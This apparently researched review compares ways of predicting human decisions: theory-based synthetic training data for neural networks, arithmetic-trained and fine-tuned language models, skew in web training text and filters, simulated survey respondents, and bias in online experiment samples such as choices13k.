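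These are the mean squared errors, multiplied by 100:

| Model | 2015 competition | 2018 competition |
|---|---|---|
| Same type of network, human data only | 7.39 | – |
| BEAST | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Competition winner | 0.88 | 0.57 |
| Network trained on BEAST, then on human data | 0.53 | 0.48 |

In the 2015 competition, the network without BEAST typically missed by 27 percentage points, BEAST itself by 10, and the combination by 7. The network's score without BEAST was 7.39 (lower is better), which is close to useless, since guessing 50% every time would score 8.3 if the true percentages were spread evenly from 0 to 100.

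The size of the improvement over the winners is less certain. Bourgin and colleagues already had the 2015 results when they tried about 20,000 versions of the network to find a good design. Competition test sets are also small. When the team drew samples of 210 problems from a much larger dataset, BEAST's error varied a great deal between samples.

### What happens when human data are plentiful

To get a better test, Bourgin and colleagues collected that larger dataset, choices13k. They picked 13,006 problems at random from their synthetic collection and recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person worked through 16 problems with feedback and four without. They earned $0.75 plus a bonus of 10% of their winnings from one randomly chosen problem, or no bonus if they lost money on it. The researchers excluded people who chose the option on the same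 side of the screen more than 80% of the time. The dataset contains 242,879 judgments, with an average of 16 people per problem. It was the largest public dataset of risky choices at the time.

They set aside a fifth of the problems for testing and varied how much of the rest the network could learn from:

| Share of the human training data | Approximate number of problems | Reduction in error from starting with BEAST |
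|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 0.023 |
| 25% | 2,600 | 0.0009 |
| 50% | 5,200 | 0.0003 |
| 75% | 7,800 | 0.0002 |
| 100% | 10,400 | 0.00002 |

With 100 problems, the network that started with BEAST had an error of 0.016, against 0.039 for the one that started from random settings. With all the data, roughly ten thousand problems, the errors were 0.00945 and 0.00947, so almost no benefit from BEAST remained. With about 420 problems, the BEAST-trained network's error was already down to 0.0138, slightly better than the 0.0141 that a random forest, a standard machine-learning method, reached with the whole training set.

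A network trained on enough choices can learn much of the theory without being given it. Oh and Gobet describe a later network, trained on about 13,000 of these problems, that learned prospect theory's S-shaped value curve and regularities that all 21 existing theories had missed.

Noise may exaggerate how closely the two networks converged, because both may have had little predictable behaviour left to learn. Each observed percentage comes from only 16 people, so it is imprecise. For a problem that divides people evenly, sampling alone could produce a squared error as high as 0.25/16, or about 0.016, though the error would be lower if individuals varied their answers when they faced the same problem again.

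The method could also be part of the reason. The influence of a starting point fades as training continues, whereas an input remains available for every prediction. The 2018 winner, now called BEAST-GB, uses BEAST as an input. *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2025), the later journal version of the competition paper, reports that BEAST-GB predicted choices in two large datasets more accurately than neural networks trained on extensive data. So the theory can still help when data are plentiful, but perhaps not through synthetic training examples.

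### The same recipe for learning rules

The approach has recently worked outside gambling. Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026), in *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, applied it to four tasks in which people learn rules from examples. In one, a hidden program produces numbers between 1 and 100. If it has produced 60, 80, 10 and 30, 20 seems a likely next number and 53 doesn't. The existing theory is a Bayesian model that starts with a probability for each of 5,084 possible rules, such as "multiples of 10" or "all numbers from 50 to 60", and updates these probabilities as examples arrive.

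For this task, Lake and colleagues generated 100,000 artificial puzzles by picking a rule at random and then picking numbers that fit it. They trained a network on these, then fine-tuned it on human answers about 178 sets of numbers. They also trained one network on the synthetic data alone and another on the human data alone. These are the total negative log-likelihoods on new human answers, so lower is better, and only figures in the same row are comparable:

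| Task | Synthetic data only | Human data only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number rules | 31,436 | 31,465 | 28,158 |
| Logical rules | 77,250 | 106,926 | 69,424 |
| Categories learned by trial and error | 5,601 | 5,925 | 5,261 |
| Instructions in an invented language | 466 | 1,654 | 344 |

Training on synthetic and human data together gave the best predictions every time, and training on human data alone gave the worst. The number task illustrates what fine-tuning corrects. Given 66 and 78, the Bayesian model assigns a probability of 53% to "multiples of 6" and only 5% to "even numbers", but most people don't notice that both numbers are multiples of 6. After fine-tuning, the network's predictions were consistent with a probability of 46% for "even numbers".

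Human answers can also improve the theory directly. Lake and colleagues fitted a very flexible version of the Bayesian model, with over half a million adjustable parameters, to the same 178 sets. It achieved 82% of the network's improvement over the original theory, so most of the improvement in this task didn't require a neural network. For most Bayesian models, though, such direct fitting isn't feasible.

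In the trial-and-error task, the benefit also carried over to a second study, which other researchers ran six years after the first. When predicting the second study's participants, a network fine-tuned on the first study achieved 88% of the improvement that came from fine-tuning on the second study itself.

### Teaching arithmetic instead of a theory

A theory like BEAST already contains decades of research on how people choose. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024), in *Language Models Trained to Do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, tried something more basic, which was to train a model on the problem people face and leave out how they solve it. Anyone comparing gambles rationally has to multiply probabilities by amounts and add up the results. Choices over time need similar sums:

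PV = Σ dᵗxₜ

Here PV is the present value, xₜ is the payment at time t, and d is the discount for waiting. If people discount money by 1% a day, $80 in 30 days is worth 0.99³⁰ × $80, or about $59, today.

Arithmetic-GPT has 10 million parameters, about 1/7,000 as many as Llama 3 70B. It was trained from scratch on a million equations such as 0.5 × 100 = 50. Its vocabulary consists of numbers and symbols, and its training data included no English text or records of human choices.

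Zhu, Yan and Griffiths made two main versions of the equations. In the uniform version, every probability and every amount up to 300 was equally common. In the realistic version, probabilities near 0 and 1 were more common than those in the middle, as in the phrases English speakers use for chances. Small amounts were also more common than large ones, as in payments from British bank accounts. They expected the realistic version to make the model's representation of numbers more like people's.

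A model that only does sums can't choose between gambles. The researchers therefore froze Arithmetic-GPT, gave it the calculation for each option, and recorded its embeddings, the lists of numbers by which the model represents its input. They then fitted a regression that predicted people's choices from the embeddings. The table gives the share of the variation in human choices that each approach explained on the no-feedback part of choices13k:

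| Model | Scored on the choices used for fitting | Scored on new choices |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic-GPT, realistic numbers | 70.8% | 57.7% |
| Arithmetic-GPT, uniform numbers | 69.3% | 56.4% |
| Arithmetic-GPT, realistic numbers with scrambled answers | 61.4% | 38.5% |
| Arithmetic-GPT, untrained | 21.0% | 33.1% |
| Llama 3 70B, embeddings of the problem in words | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| Prospect theory | 51.5% | – |
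| Network trained directly on human choices | 82.7% | 62.3% |

The two columns use slightly different regressions, which is probably why the untrained model's score goes up.

### How much did the equations contribute?

Arithmetic-GPT was never trained on human choices, but the regression behind the 70.8% figure was fitted to thousands of them. The regression could use three embeddings of 320 numbers each, so it had up to 960 coefficients to fit. Even when the embeddings came from a network with random weights, it explained 33.1% of the variation in new choices. Training the network on arithmetic raised that by about 25 points. Prospect theory has only a handful of parameters, so its fit should be only slightly worse on new choices, and Arithmetic-GPT's real advantage over it is probably closer to 6 points than 19.

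Realistic numbers added only 1.3 points on new choices, while scrambling the answers lowered the score by 19. The benefit came from learning to calculate correctly, which took surprisingly little data. A version trained on 10,000 equations did as well as the one trained on a million.

Zhu, Yan and Griffiths attach more importance to the realistic numbers, because training on them made the model's internal scales for money and probability curve as they do in prospect theory. The best-fitting γ was 0.58, close to the human estimate of 0.61. The match was poorer for α, which was 0.42, below the usual human range, and for λ, which was 1.4, well below the human estimate of 2.25. The version trained on uniformly distributed numbers had less human-like curves but predicted choices nearly as well, so the curves can't account for much of the accuracy.

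Arithmetic-GPT's lead over Llama 3 was narrow and depended on the task. On new choices between smaller sums now and larger sums later, Llama explained 89.9% of the variation in the larger of two datasets, against 83.7% for Arithmetic-GPT, but was slightly behind on the smaller one. Llama was also slightly ahead, 65.6% to 64.3%, on the full choices13k dataset, which includes the choices people made after feedback.

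This comparison is now mainly of historical interest. Llama 3 dates from 2024 and was poor at calculating expected values, getting the whole-number part right only 21% of the time with uniform numbers and 39% with realistic ones. The researchers also used the chat version, and post-training can make a model worse at predicting people.

### Newer language models

Later studies have fine-tuned language models on the same gambles, which is a fairer test of what web training contributes. In *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) put the choices13k problems into words and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on about 13,000 of them. Its mean squared error on other problems was between 0.0144 and 0.0155 across three training methods. They compare this with an error of 0.0113 for the best neural network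 from 2021, which takes the payoffs and odds as numerical inputs.

In *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (Marantz and Plonsky, 2025), a much larger model, GPT-4o, came closer. After fine-tuning on 935 choices13k problems, it had an error of 0.0104 on another 104, compared with 0.0094 for BEAST-GB. The difference and the test are both small, and GPT-4o is now old, but the result suggests that web training had not made a good theory redundant for gambles with stated odds.

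Synthetic answers can also change how a language model reasons. In a second experiment, Zhu, Xie and colleagues replaced the human percentages with the choices of an imaginary person who always maximises expected value. The model's written reasoning soon focused on calculating expected values, though it still occasionally mentioned risk aversion. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) uses this effect deliberately. To give GPT-4o fixed preferences, it fine-tunes the model on answers calculated from two formulas, one for a selfish player and one for a player with moral concerns. A forecaster who trained a model on the same data would be predicting the choices of imaginary people, and would still need real choices to find out how far actual people differ from them.

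### Gambles described in words

All these theories require numbers, which most everyday decisions lack. Marantz and Plonsky therefore studied 1,000 choices between lotteries that a language model had described without stating the payoffs or odds. For example, one option might sound steady but unexciting, and the other like a treat for risk-takers. About 31 people made each choice, for real money.

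GPT-4o, fine-tuned on 900 of these choices, predicted the other 100 with an error of 0.0121. Adding 935 numerical problems with human answers to the training data reduced the error to 0.0110. Adding 20,000 numerical problems labelled by BEAST instead gave an error of 0.0123. With only 100 test problems, these differences are too small to rely on. Still, there is no sign that the synthetic data helped, even though it contained about twenty times as many problems as the human data.

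Marantz and Plonsky also tried translating the descriptions into the theory's terms. They had a language model judge each pair of options on the points that matter in BEAST, such as which option had the better worst case, and trained a conventional model on the answers. Its error was 0.0395, the highest of all the main approaches. They acknowledge that their translation was crude, which may be part of the problem. But someone deciding whether to settle a lawsuit has a lawyer's opinion and no stated odds, so getting a prediction from BEAST would require making up the odds first.

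## Whose opinions web-trained models reproduce, and how much disagreement they miss

When a language model overestimates support for a policy, the error may be specific to that question, or it may come from a bias towards the views of the people who wrote most of the model's training text. If the model always favoured the views of young Americans, a researcher could measure that bias once and adjust for it, but if the bias changed with the subject, they would have to check every new question.

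*Calibrated to Whom?* (Asseri and Asseri, 2026) lists several studies in which models' answers to value surveys resembled those of Americans or other Westerners, sometimes even when the question was in another language. But *Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) reviews research that found biases on the World Values Survey that changed from topic to topic. Such errors are still skew on each question, because asking the model again doesn't remove them, though they might look random across a whole questionnaire.

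### How skew gets into web text

A fairly small and unusual group of people wrote or selected much of the text that developers value most. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built the training set for GPT-2, an early language model, from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted at least three times. In 2016, 71% of Reddit's users were men, 59% were aged 18 to 29, 43% were liberal and 19% were conservative. In an open copy of the training set, 1% of the websites supplied 75% of the documents, with the BBC and the Guardian at the top. Similarly, a small number of editors write most of Wikipedia, and few of them are women or live in rural areas.

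English also dominates web data. Seven of the ten people English Wikipedia mentions most often are American presidents, even though it covers the whole world. Someone who discusses pensions only in Arabic or Lithuanian has little influence on a model trained mainly on English.

What people publish also differs from what they say in private. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) studied African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar that many Black Americans speak. They used a classifier to find examples in C4, the cleaned-up sample of the web. About 12% of the documents it found shared phrases with hip-hop lyrics. Three native speakers read a sample and judged that 51% of the texts with features of the language probably didn't come from a native speaker. Some came from companies' social media accounts. A model trained on this text could learn how a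 brand imitates Black customers but not much about what those customers would buy.

### What the filters remove

Cleaning the text can add to the skew. The makers of C4 removed every document containing a word from a block list of mostly obscene words. In 2021, Dodge and colleagues showed that this disproportionately removed text in African American Language. Deas and colleagues later counted 447,032 documents in that variety without the block list and 280,604 with it. The list removed 37% of these documents, compared with about 8% of all documents.

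Developers also use quality filters, which score each page by how closely it resembles text the developers consider good. The filter for GPT-3 compared pages with Wikipedia, books and articles linked on Reddit. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt it from OpenAI's description and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high-school newspapers. Articles from larger schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas tended to score higher.

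The filter also gave some subjects and styles higher scores. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, an article about Donald Trump and the election scored 35 percentage points higher than one about food, and doubling an article's length added nine points. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by five points, which is a drawback for predicting choices because people usually describe their own decisions in the first person.

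These effects depend heavily on a filter's examples of good text. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes a filter that scored shorter texts higher, apparently because its examples were short.

Newer audits show that the problem persists. Deas and colleagues tested 16 automated filters, and 13 were more likely to remove African American Language than the English associated with white Americans. African American Language's share of documents ranged from 0.18% in RedPajama-v2, a lightly filtered collection, to 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational pages. These figures are rough, because native speakers who checked documents that a classifier had labelled as African American Language found features of it in fewer than half.

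Some filters remove mentions of Western women at a higher rate than mentions of Western men, and others do the reverse. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) ran seven filters on samples of web pages from August 2024 and counted how many mentions of well-known people each one removed. C4's block list removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. A quality filter based on Reddit-linked pages removed 33% of the mentions of Western women and 45% of those of Western men.

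Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that filters affect women most, but their figures support this only for filters meant to remove harmful content. Women made up about 21% of mentions before any filtering, so most of the imbalance was already there. By these figures, women's share would stay at about 21% after the block list and rise to about 25% after the quality filter. The study also counts the people mentioned on pages, not the people who wrote them, so it provides little evidence about whose opinions survive filtering.

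### Does the text lean left?

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled documents from six open training sets and had two language models label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. The four sets for training base models contained between 1.66 and 2.55 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. In the two post-training sets, the ratios were about 4.5 and 6.3. The true ratios may be higher, because the labelling models missed left-leaning documents more often than right-leaning ones.

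They also compared the documents with the models' opinions on eight issues, such as immigration and welfare. The correlation between a model's positions and those in its training text averaged 0.88. Most of the base models already had the lean, though they answered less consistently.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The four datasets for training base models had very similar political positions (average correlation 0.96), so a model's opinions would probably match another model's training text almost as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that changing the text would change the model. They also didn't compare the text with public opinion, so text that favours more environmental protection may simply reflect what most people want.

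Still, ordinary filtering seems to do little to change which way the text leans. The developers had filtered their collections differently, which affected how strongly the text leaned on some issues, but not the direction.

Left-leaning documents more often covered minority rights, renewable energy and affordable housing, while right-leaning documents more often covered taxation, gun laws and Christianity. If people write mostly about what worries them, the text on each subject may come disproportionately from one side. A model could then lean in different directions on different topics, which would help explain why researchers disagree about whether models' errors follow a pattern.

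### Simulated survey respondents

Researchers hoped to avoid some of this skew by telling the model whom to imitate. In 2023, Argyle and colleagues proposed simulating a survey sample by putting people's demographic details in the prompt. Asseri and Asseri report that Santurkar and colleagues found, the same year, that models' opinions matched some groups better than others, and that describing a group to the model only partly aligned its answers with that group's opinions. Bisbee and colleagues (2024) pointed out that simulated respondents could match the human average but disagreed with one another too little.

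More recently, Asseri and Asseri tested Jev, a model TypeSafe released in September 2026. They gave it 24 questions from an international survey of values, such as how important it is to have a job that family and friends respect. Jev answered as 12 Saudi and 12 American personas, matched by age and gender, and also with no persona. The researchers repeated everything in English and Arabic with eight phrasings of the request, collecting 288,000 answers.

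Without a persona, Jev gave answers much closer to those of its American personas than to those of its Saudi personas, but they were not typical even of the American ones. On a line from the American average to the Saudi average, they fell 8% of the way along in English and 6% in Arabic. In English, they were also 61 points away from the line, which is only about 100 points long.

Switching the persona from American to Saudi moved the answers in the same direction as the published difference between the two countries. The shift was 87% of the expected distance in English and 62% in Arabic. The language of the questions seemed to matter more than the language of the persona description.

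These totals hide some large errors. Jev exaggerated the gap on "indulgence", a measure of how freely people enjoy themselves, by nearly a factor of three. It also reversed the gap on "long-term orientation". The published Saudi score is 10 points above the American one, but Jev's Saudi personas scored 33 points below its American ones, largely because they attached more importance to national pride and doing favours for friends.

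The published scores come from different people and periods, so they only roughly indicate the size of the true difference. Jev's errors were clearly systematic, though, because its answers typically varied by only 0.03 on a five-point scale when the researchers repeated a question. The skew took a different form on each dimension, so no single adjustment for an American lean would have removed it.

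### A wrong average or too little disagreement

A model can also get the average right and still be badly wrong about a population. Suppose a company asks its staff how many days a week they want to work from home, and 60% say three. The table compares their answers with three sets of predictions. The last column gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence in bits, so lower is better:

| | 1 day | 2 days | 3 days | 4 days | 5 days | Average | Divergence |
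|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 5% | 15% | 60% | 15% | 5% | 3.0 | 0 |
| Narrow model | 0.5% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 3.0 | 1.38 |
| Skewed model | 10% | 40% | 35% | 10% | 5% | 2.6 | 0.29 |
| Equal probabilities | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 3.0 | 0.63 |

The narrow model predicts the majority answer and the average exactly, but a company that relied on it would introduce a three-day rule for everyone and then discover that 40% of the staff wanted something else. The skewed model gets the most common answer wrong, but its answers would at least show the company that people disagree.

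Saxena and colleagues found that most language models make the narrow model's mistake. They used a survey in which the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asks American households what they would do with 10% more income, and what they would do with 10% less. Each question has seven answers, such as saving all the extra money or using it to pay off debts. The researchers described 1,000 of the households to each model, including their age, education and income, and compared the models' combined answers with the real ones:

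| Predictions | Divergence from the human answers, in bits |
|---|---|
| Four leading decision models | about 0.24 to 0.43 |
| GLM Flash and Gemini Argon | about 0.55 |
| Equal probabilities for all seven answers | 0.66 |
| The other six language models | 1.22 to 2.47 |

Six of the eight language models, including versions of GPT-6 and Claude, did worse than a forecast that used no information, because they concentrated their answers on too few options. The language models and the leading decision models did about equally well on a test that rewards picking the most common human answer.

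In the job-choice experiment, the share of people choosing an office job over a more flexible one shifted gradually as the pay gap changed. The leading decision models followed this pattern, but the language models tended to switch abruptly from one job to the other. Because the language models miss this variation, an employer using them might conclude that a small pay rise would attract either nobody or everybody.

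All the data in the spending survey and the job-choice experiment come from the United States, and Saxena and colleagues think the models had probably seen some of the results during training. That could make both types of model look better than they are, but it doesn't explain why the language models did so much worse.

### What decision models get wrong

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė ran a harder test, using a questionnaire in a language that is much rarer online. In the original study, 263 Lithuanian employees had answered 68 questions about their performance, their engagement and changes at work. The researchers gave 14 decision models the profiles of 100 of these employees, each listing 11 details such as age, education and job. They scored how well each model's probabilities predicted each person's answers, using a measure that penalises a forecast more when the real answer is further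 away on the scale.

They used a simple forecast for comparison, which ignored the profile and assumed that each person would answer like the other employees:

| Forecast | Error compared with the other employees' answers |
|---|---|
| Regression on the profiles of real employees | 1% lower |
| Decision models' probabilities | 6% to 55% higher, median 20% |
| Equal probabilities | 42% higher |
| Language models' repeated answers | 41% to 104% higher, median 57% |
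| Decision models' probabilities rounded to one answer | 48% to 105% higher |

The figure for language models comes from a smaller panel of about 30 employees, in which 31 models imitated each employee 20 times. These models again typically did worse than assigning equal probability to every option.

Their answers varied far too little. The median entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of answers is, was 0.32, compared with 1.36 for the human answers and 1.37 for the decision models. This is equivalent to choosing among 1.4 equally likely answers instead of 3.9. Answers for one person should vary less than a whole workforce's, but only slightly less when the model is given nothing but that person's profile, because even a regression on real employees' profiles improved the forecast by just 1%.

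The decision models' forecasts had about the right amount of spread, but much of it was over the wrong answers. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė replaced a decision model's individual forecasts with its average forecast for everyone, the error was still 7% to 51% higher than that of a forecast based on the other employees' answers. Most of the decision models' error therefore came from wrong forecasts of how employees in general would answer.

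The decision models also underestimated at least one real difference between groups. Managers gave more positive answers than other employees by 0.46 standard deviations. Changing the job in the profile moved the typical language model's answers by 0.47 standard deviations, but the typical decision model's by only 0.22. A company that wants to know what managers think might be better off with a language model, even though its simulated managers would agree with one another too much.

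A simulated person's answers can also be too consistent. The average correlation between two questions was 0.22 among the real employees but 0.36 in the typical language model's answers, so simulated employees who liked their jobs tended to be more positive about other things than real ones were. The typical decision model came closer, at 0.28, but it mostly made all of a person's answers rise or fall together and was worse at reproducing which questions were most closely related.

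Newer language models showed no improvement. On a score that combines the spread of answers, the correlations between them and several other properties, the 11 latest models had a median of 0.64, compared with 0.70 for 36 older ones. This difference could be due to chance.

### Training objective or training data?

Decision models are generally language models adapted to return probabilities, so their advantage doesn't come from avoiding web text. In *Releasing the Inner Jev*, Geuter, Cheng and Alvarez-Melis (2026) showed that some language models need little adaptation. They gave Gemma 4 31B, an ordinary assistant from Google, questions with lettered options and recorded the probability it assigned to each letter. On a test of 2,352 decisions that rewards both accuracy and well-judged confidence, Gemma scored 79.6 without further training, and Jev scored 80.1.

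Gemma's probabilities were too extreme, so the researchers softened them with temperature scaling, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 100%. With T set to 2, the narrow model's 98% for three days at home becomes 78%, and each of the other answers rises from 0.5% to 5.6%. The model's divergence from the staff's answers falls from 1.38 to 0.19, without any new data about people. The same scaling leaves two days as the skewed model's most common answer and raises its average only from 2.6 to about 2.8.

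Some of the missing disagreement is therefore already inside language models, but the usual way of collecting answers hides it. Rounding also hid disagreement in the Lithuanian study, where it made the decision models' forecasts worse than giving every answer equal probability. Sampling settings can also narrow a language model's answers. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė usually set the temperature to 0.7 where a provider allowed it, which makes likely answers even more likely.

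Training a model with rewards for answers that raters prefer can also exaggerate a majority, as in the example of forgiving a betrayal. Developers can instead train a decision model with a proper scoring rule, which gives the best expected score only to a model that reports the true probabilities. *this-that-model-1.0* (2026) combines two such rules: cross-entropy, the penalty that base models learn from, and the Brier score, which squares the error in each probability.

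But a scoring rule only makes a model match the answers in its training data, and most of those answers don't show how people disagree. Geuter and colleagues then fine-tuned Gemma on 261,561 questions, which raised its score to 89.0. Only 9,168 of these questions, or 3.5%, recorded how human votes split, and the researchers averaged those votes with another AI model's answers. Many of the other questions had a single correct answer.

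A model can learn from such questions how likely an answer is to be right, which can differ from the share of people who would choose it. A decision model might assign a 90% probability to saving the extra income as the sensible choice, even if only a third of households would save it. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) gives an example in which two passages were both correct, but three decision models each gave the same one more than 90% of the probability.

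It isn't clear, then, why decision models fit the spending survey so well. A model that is unsure which answer is right will spread its probability across several answers, and this may happen to resemble a population that disagrees. The closest we have to a direct comparison is GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI provides as both a language model and a decision model. In Saxena and colleagues' survey, the language model's divergence was about 1.6, while the decision version did about as well as the leading decision models. However, nobody outside OpenAI can check whether the two versions are otherwise the same.

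The evidence suggests that the objective and how answers are read cause much of the narrowness, while the wrong averages depend more on what the model has learned about people. Jev returns probabilities but still leans towards its American personas. In the Lithuanian study, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė mixed each decision model's forecast with the answers of 163 other employees, and the best mixtures gave the model a weight of only 5% to 25%.

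## Why a large online experiment and laboratory studies disagree about risky choice

Experiments avoid many of the problems of web text because researchers control what participants see and can pay them for real choices, but the results can still be skewed. The choices13k dataset, which records how Amazon Mechanical Turk workers answered about 13,000 gambles, is a good test case because laboratories in Israel had already run nearly the same experiment with students. If neither dataset were skewed, a model trained on one should predict the other well.

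### What choices13k seemed to show

*Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues, 2021) compared families of theories on 9,831 of the problems. Each family was represented by a neural network with certain restrictions. The expected-utility network could learn any curve for how much people value money, but it had to multiply those values by the stated odds and add up the results. The prospect-theory network could also learn any curve for how people weigh the odds. The least restricted network took both gambles as input and could predict anything, so a gamble's appeal could depend on the alternative.

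Peterson and colleagues measured how often each network predicted the majority's choice. Seror (2026), in *A Random Rule Model*, later reported mean squared errors for the same types of model on choices13k:

| What the model can learn | Majority choices predicted correctly | Mean squared error × 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Values of payoffs (expected utility) | 81.4% | 2.22 |
| Values of payoffs and weights for odds (prospect theory) | 82.3% | 2.06 |
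| Anything about the two gambles | 84.8% | 1.34 |
| Mixture of Theories | 84.2% | 1.14 |

Peterson and colleagues concluded that people judge a gamble partly by comparing it with the alternative, which expected utility and prospect theory don't allow. They also found that the ranking of theories depended on the amount of data. The modern version of prospect theory did better than the original on small samples but worse on large ones. BEAST, the theory that won the competitions, did best on small samples but fell behind the unrestricted network as the data grew.

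An unrestricted network predicts well but explains little, so Peterson and colleagues built the Mixture of Theories, which has two curves for money and two for odds and weights them differently depending on the problem. In *Machine Learning for Modeling Human Decisions*, Reichman, Peterson and Griffiths describe it as prospect theory with loss aversion and probability weights that depend on context. When one gamble is plainly better than the other, the model doesn't use the curves and predicts the same percentage every time. Peterson and colleagues added this rule because the classic theories had done particularly badly on such gambles.

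The squared error falls by almost half from the top of the table to the bottom, but the share of majority choices predicted correctly rises by only about three percentage points. Much of the improvement therefore comes from predicting how large the majority will be, which is also where the online and laboratory data disagree.

### Testing each model on the other experiment

Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, tested how well models transfer between choices13k and the earlier experiments. Their laboratory data came from the 2015 competition, which had only 150 problems, so they first trained the laboratory network on BEAST's synthetic answers. These are the mean squared errors, multiplied by 100:

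| Network trained on | Laboratory test problems | Online test problems |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory choices | 0.53 | 2.77 |
| Online choices only | 1.94 | 1.30 |

On laboratory problems, the laboratory network typically missed by 7 percentage points and the online network by 14. On online problems, the laboratory network missed by 17 and the online network by 11. In both cases, the network trained on the other group did much worse. Errors on the two sets of problems aren't directly comparable, because each online percentage comes from a small group of people, which makes it harder for any model to predict.

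Overfitting is an unlikely explanation, since each network predicted new problems from its own experiment well. The other machine-learning methods that Thomas and colleagues tried also did better on the kind of data they were trained on. The choice of gambles probably isn't the main cause either, because the online problems were generated by the same procedure as those in the 2015 competition. The most likely remaining explanation is that the two groups of people behaved differently. Choices13k has nearly ninety times as many problems as the competition, but its size did not make up for this difference.

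### Closer to 50:50

The two experiments had few problems in common, so Thomas and colleagues couldn't compare the answers directly. Instead, they had both networks predict the same online problems and looked for what explained the gap between the predictions. The basic description of each gamble explained only 12% of the variation in this gap. Adding simple comparisons, such as the difference in expected value, raised this to 49%, and adding measures from psychology raised it to 58%. The measures that mattered most all reflected how much better one gamble was than the other. When one was much better, the online network predicted a percentage closer to 50% than the other network did.

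The clearest cases are those where one gamble "stochastically dominates" the other, meaning that it offers at least as good a chance of reaching any given amount, and a better chance for some amounts. Thomas and colleagues give this example:

| | $12 | $14 | $90 | $96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble A | 5% | 5% | – | 90% |
| Gamble B | 10% | – | 5% | 85% |

A has a better chance of paying at least $14 (95% versus 90%), the same chance of paying at least $90, and a better chance of paying $96. Anyone who prefers more money to less should choose A, however they feel about risk.

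About 16% of the choices13k problems are of this kind. For 95% of such problems in the laboratory data, the share of participants choosing the better gamble was between 84% and 100%. Online, the range was 62% to 97%. Small groups give more variable percentages, which could widen the online range but wouldn't move the whole range down.

### Guessing and decision noise

Thomas and colleagues suspected that the online workers chose more randomly, so they adjusted the laboratory network's predictions in two steps. They assumed that a fraction g of participants guess and that everyone else chooses like the students but less reliably:

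online share = g × 50% + (1 − g) × softened laboratory prediction

To soften a prediction, they multiplied its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), by a factor f, which is equivalent to temperature scaling with T = 1/f. The best fit to the online training data had g = 27.6% and f = 0.62. If the laboratory network predicts that 90% will choose a gamble, softening lowers this to 80%, and the guessers lower it to 72%. The two steps together change a prediction of 70% to 59%.

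This adjustment, which uses two numbers, cut the error on online problems from 2.77 to 1.53. That closed 84% of the gap to the network trained only on online choices, which had an error of 1.30. It closed 70% of the gap to the best network, which was trained on BEAST's synthetic answers and then on online choices and had an error of 1.00. Thomas and colleagues say only that the adjustment accounts for more than half of the discrepancy. It also made predictions for the students worse, raising the error from 0.53 to 1.43.

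A random forest trained on the laboratory data provides some accidental support. Random forests average the predictions of many decision trees, so they tend to avoid extreme predictions. This one did worse than the network on laboratory problems, at 1.10, but much better on online ones, at 1.76, without any adjustment for noise. However, it also had extra inputs based on psychological theory, which may have helped.

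Random behaviour by individual workers therefore skewed the dataset, and recruiting another 15,000 workers from the same place would not have removed the skew.

But the 27.6% can't be read as the proportion of people who guessed, because Thomas and colleagues had only the share choosing each gamble, which would be the same whether a quarter of the workers always guessed or all of them guessed a quarter of the time. Differences in taste can also produce an even split. *To each their own theory* fitted more than 20 theories to each of 300 people and found that almost every theory was the best fit for some of them. Taste can't easily explain choosing a dominated gamble, though, so at least some of the flattening must come from error.

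### How careless are online participants?

Gupta, Rigotti and Wilson (2021), in *The Experimenters' Dilemma*, measured carelessness more directly. They spent about $1,650 on each of three groups: students in a laboratory, workers on Mechanical Turk, and workers on Prolific, a website that vets its participants more carefully. Everyone played simple two-player games, including two with an obviously better choice. In one of these, cooperating earned a player $17 instead of $16 if the other player cooperated, and $12 instead of $10 if the other didn't. Cooperating also raised the players' combined earnings, so a player had no selfish or altruistic reason to refuse.

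| | Laboratory | Prolific | Mechanical Turk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 74 | 385 | 548 |
| Estimated share choosing without regard to the payoffs | 14% | 19% | 60% |
| Cost per participant | $22.08 | $4.36 | $3.01 |

These participants had all passed a quiz on the rules, but some of the Mechanical Turk workers still seem to have picked whichever option came first. Their choices changed when Gupta and colleagues reversed the order. Snowberg and Yariv had earlier found that Mechanical Turk workers answered repeated questions less consistently than students did, although traits such as risk aversion correlated with one another similarly in both groups.

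The 60% figure is probably too high for choices13k. Games against another player take more thought than choosing between two gambles. Gupta and colleagues also mention concerns that the quality of Mechanical Turk data had fallen in the previous two years, and workers completed the choices13k gambles before that period. The choices13k team accepted only workers who had completed at least 500 tasks with a 95% approval rate. But their filter for people who favoured one side of the screen doesn't catch someone who clicks at random.

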